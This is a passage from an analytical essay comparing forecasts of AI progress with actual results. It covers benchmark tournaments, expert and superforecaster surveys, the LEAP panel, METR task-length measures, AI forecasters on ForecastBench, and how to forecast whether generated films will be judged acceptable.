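| Economic indicators | 10 | 37 |
| Computing power | 10 | 24 |
| Number of research papers | 17 | 23 |

The bias on benchmarks was strongest for images. Of the 19 outcomes, 15 were above the forecast median and 10 were in the top quarter of the forecast, where a calibrated forecaster would expect about five. The mean log score for these questions was −0.30, so a forecast that spread probability evenly would have scored better.

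The deadlines help explain the error. Forecasters were reasonably good at predicting progress two years ahead, but far too sure that records would stand for the next few months. Six of the seven image results for June 2021 landed in the top quarter of the forecast, compared with three of six for January 2022 and one of six for February 2023. On PASCAL-Context, a test of labeling every part of a picture, the middle half of the June 2021 forecast was only 0.07 points wide, but the best result was 1.55 points above the median. Prieto suspects that forecasters settled on the existing record as weeks passed without news, and then a new paper beat it.

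These 19 results amount to far fewer than 19 independent tests, because the same benchmarks appear at several dates. They also measure how well programs recognize things in pictures, which is a separate skill from making pictures.

On the two game questions, forecasters instead overestimated progress. Their median forecast for the best score on Montezuma's Revenge by February 2023 was 1.48 million points, about 34 times the actual record, which stayed at 43,791. Brundage had also been too optimistic about this game in 2017. The median alone is a poor summary of the forecast, which had an excellent log score of 5.34 because it put a narrow peak of probability on the existing record and another near the top of the range.

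Earlier checks found no consistent bias toward predicting faster or slower progress. *An examination of Metaculus resolved AI predictions*, from 2021, found 16 numerical questions whose results could be clearly classed as faster or slower progress than predicted, and they split eight to eight. As in the tournament, an even split could hide opposite errors on different subjects.

### Experts, superforecasters and the public on the same questions

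In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 experts and superforecasters about threats to humanity and related trends. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* covers the first 38 of the 172 questions to resolve, including four about AI test results.

| Result | Probability from superforecasters | Probability from experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
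| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| **Average** | **9.7%** | **24.6%** |

Superforecasters and experts both expected much slower progress than occurred, and the superforecasters were further off. Both groups did poorly on the Olympiad question, with Brier scores of 0.95 for superforecasters and 0.84 for experts.

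The experts' advantage may have come from optimism rather than knowledge of AI. Experts on climate technology also expected faster progress than superforecasters did, but their optimism made them less accurate. The climate experts' median forecast for carbon dioxide captured from the air in 2024 was 0.60 million tonnes, the superforecasters' was 0.32 million, and the actual figure was 0.01 million. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

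Overall, a sample of educated members of the public scored at roughly the 3rd percentile of the other participants. But individual experts and superforecasters did not beat a formula that continued the current trend. Taking the median of their forecasts made them much more accurate, but still not clearly better than the formula. The formula had an advantage because many questions were about slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that did not happen.

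### Forecasts for the end of 2025

In a survey by the website AI Digest, 421 people predicted the state of AI at the end of 2025. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reviewed the results with the survey's organizers. Most respondents came through AI Digest's newsletter and social media. Half expected machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, so the group was not typical of the public or of AI researchers.

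The table compares the gain respondents expected during the year with the actual gain. A ratio below 1 means AI improved more than the median forecast. The last column shows how many of their 80% ranges contained the right answer.

| Question | Start | Median forecast | Actual | Expected gain / actual gain | Ranges that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 0.9 | 87% |
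| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 1.3 | 87% |
| Cybench (computer security) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 0.6 | 70% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 0.7 | 86% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 1.0 | 77% |
| Yearly revenue rate of three AI companies | $4.7bn | $16bn | $30.4bn | 0.4 | 58% |

The forecasters did well on benchmarks. Their 80% ranges contained the outcome 81% of the time on average, but this amounts to only five tests of calibration, because all the ranges for a given question depend on the same outcome. The forecasters did worse on effects outside the laboratory. They expected half the actual revenue, and thought 2% of Americans would name technology as the country's main problem, when about 0.6% did.

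The nearly perfect FrontierMath forecast was partly luck, because it combined earlier forecasts that tended to be too low with later ones that tended to be too high. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced that its model o3 had scored about 24%, up from a previous best of 2%. Epoch AI found that the median forecast made before the announcement was about 30% below the final result, and the median made after it was about 10% above.

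Respondents who expected human-level machines by 2030 predicted higher benchmark scores than the other respondents, but were no more accurate. A year of good benchmark forecasts therefore did little to show which group was right about the longer term.

### The expert panel of 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute also runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the institute describes in *Introducing LEAP* as a three-year survey of AI experts, superforecasters and the public. The panel's eighth round ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026.

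One question used a measure from METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems. METR times skilled people on a set of software tasks, then finds the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. The best model's result was 1.5 hours when the round opened. The panel's median forecasts for the end of 2026 were 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public, according to Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). On 8 May, with almost eight months left, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

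That already exceeded the public's median and was within 20 minutes of the experts' median. Since the question is about the longest time achieved, later models could only raise the figure. By October, Todd (2026) considered his own forecast of six hours on track (*Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*).

The experts' answers were also hard to reconcile with each other. Their forecast of a rise from 1.5 to 3.4 hours by the end of December implied doubling about every seven months. At that rate AI would reach eight hours around September 2027, but the experts' median date for eight hours was 2030. Either they expected progress to slow sharply in 2027, or they answered two related questions without comparing them, as in the researcher surveys. Superforecasters gave 2028, which fits their own short-term forecast better.

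Todd joined the panel in 2025 and compared its earlier forecasts with the results. In August 2025 he predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, and most of the panel expected a lower score. The best score was 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. The AI Digest respondents were self-selected enthusiasts, but their forecasts from several months earlier were much closer than those of the panel, whose members were chosen for their expertise.

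Todd blames his own errors partly on treating percentages as if they rose in a straight line. At low scores, going from 2% to 4% is as large a step as going from 10% to 20%, because both double the score. Someone who sees a gain of two points and expects two more will badly underestimate the next score.

The largest miss Todd reports was in mathematics. In the 2024 round of the AI Impacts researcher survey, the median forecast was that AI would solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, in about 2054. AI solved one in September 2026, about 28 years earlier than forecast. The expected wait was about 17 times as long as the actual one.

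Some forecasts for the same period expected progress too soon. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated that measured progress was about 65% as fast as in their scenario *AI 2027*, and later raised the figure to about 75%. At 65%, something they expected to take a year would take about 18 months. They were grading their own work, so any bias would probably have favored a higher figure.

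### AI systems as forecasters

AI systems can now make forecasts themselves. Most of the best ones consist of a general model and software that guides it through searching for evidence and combining several estimates. In October 2025, Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* compared such forecasts with those of superforecasters on ForecastBench, the institute's benchmark. The best model had a Brier score of 0.101 and the superforecasters had 0.081. Models were improving by about 0.016 a year, so a straight line closes the gap in

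(0.101 − 0.081) / 0.016 = 1.25 years

The Forecasting Research Institute projected that AI models would reach parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench in late 2026, with a 95% range from December 2025 to January 2028. In July 2026, the institute reported in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The projection was a few months too late but within its range, another good result for trend extrapolation.

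The comparison is disputed because the superforecasters last took part in 2024, and the institute has to adjust for the different questions since then. Good Judgment, the company that represents superforecasters, objects in *Not So Fast* that the comparison measures improving models against a fixed snapshot of superforecasters' performance. Good Judgment has a commercial interest in the answer, but the institute acknowledges the same weakness.

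Some ForecastBench questions come from prediction markets, and the systems receive the market price. Dominus (2026), in *The copier line*, calculated in August that 442 entrants scored worse than that price on these questions and that none clearly beat it, so copying the price would have outscored almost every entrant.

Live contests avoid the problem of the old human baseline. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a margin far too small to rule out luck. In the second quarter of 2025, the gap was 20 points.

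A high rank in these contests does not establish accuracy on AI milestones. Many ForecastBench questions are drawn from economic statistics, share prices and data on armed conflict, and tournaments include questions on subjects such as elections. Superforecasters earned their title on similar questions and then did worse than experts on AI. Highly ranked AI forecasters may do the same. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, writes that in the summer of 2026 leading human and AI forecasters gave a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem that year. AI solved one within months, which gave the forecast a Brier score of 0.90.

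### From benchmarks to milestones that people judge

Since forecasters have often underestimated benchmark scores, it is tempting to move every AI forecast earlier, including those about films. But a benchmark has fixed questions, an automatic score and a published history to extrapolate. Whether a generated film is good has none of these, and a forecaster has to predict two things:

chance of success = chance that the technology reaches a given level × chance that judges accept what it makes at that level

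Suppose someone gives video generators a 60% chance of reaching some technical level by 2028, and thinks judges would then accept a film half the time. The forecast is 30%, ignoring films from weaker generators. If this person raises the 60% to 90% after seeing the record on benchmarks, the forecast rises only to 45%, because benchmarks don't measure what judges will accept. The Manifold markets on animal clips were wrong mainly about how the clips would be judged.

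Developers also work directly on popular benchmarks, which is why several respondents in the AI Digest survey expected high scores on SWE-bench Verified. AI may therefore do better on tidy, automatically graded tasks than on ordinary work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared task lengths estimated from benchmarks with figures from OpenAI and Google on their own research, and found that the benchmark estimates were 33 and 41 times as long. Making a film is closer to ordinary work, since nobody can automatically check whether the story is boring.

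The judges can also change their standards. The AI Digest survey asked whether OpenAI would raise its official ratings of its models' risk in four areas. OpenAI raised three, and the median forecasts for those increases, 60%, 30% and 65%, have an average Brier score of 0.26. The fourth question has no answer because OpenAI dropped the category during the year.

LEAP uses a vote to settle one milestone of this kind. Respondents estimate the probability that more than half of LEAP's panelists will agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists. A vote gives a clear result even when the concept is vague, but it means that respondents are predicting the opinions of future panelists. A similar panel could decide whether a generated film is watchable, but forecasters would need to know who was on it.
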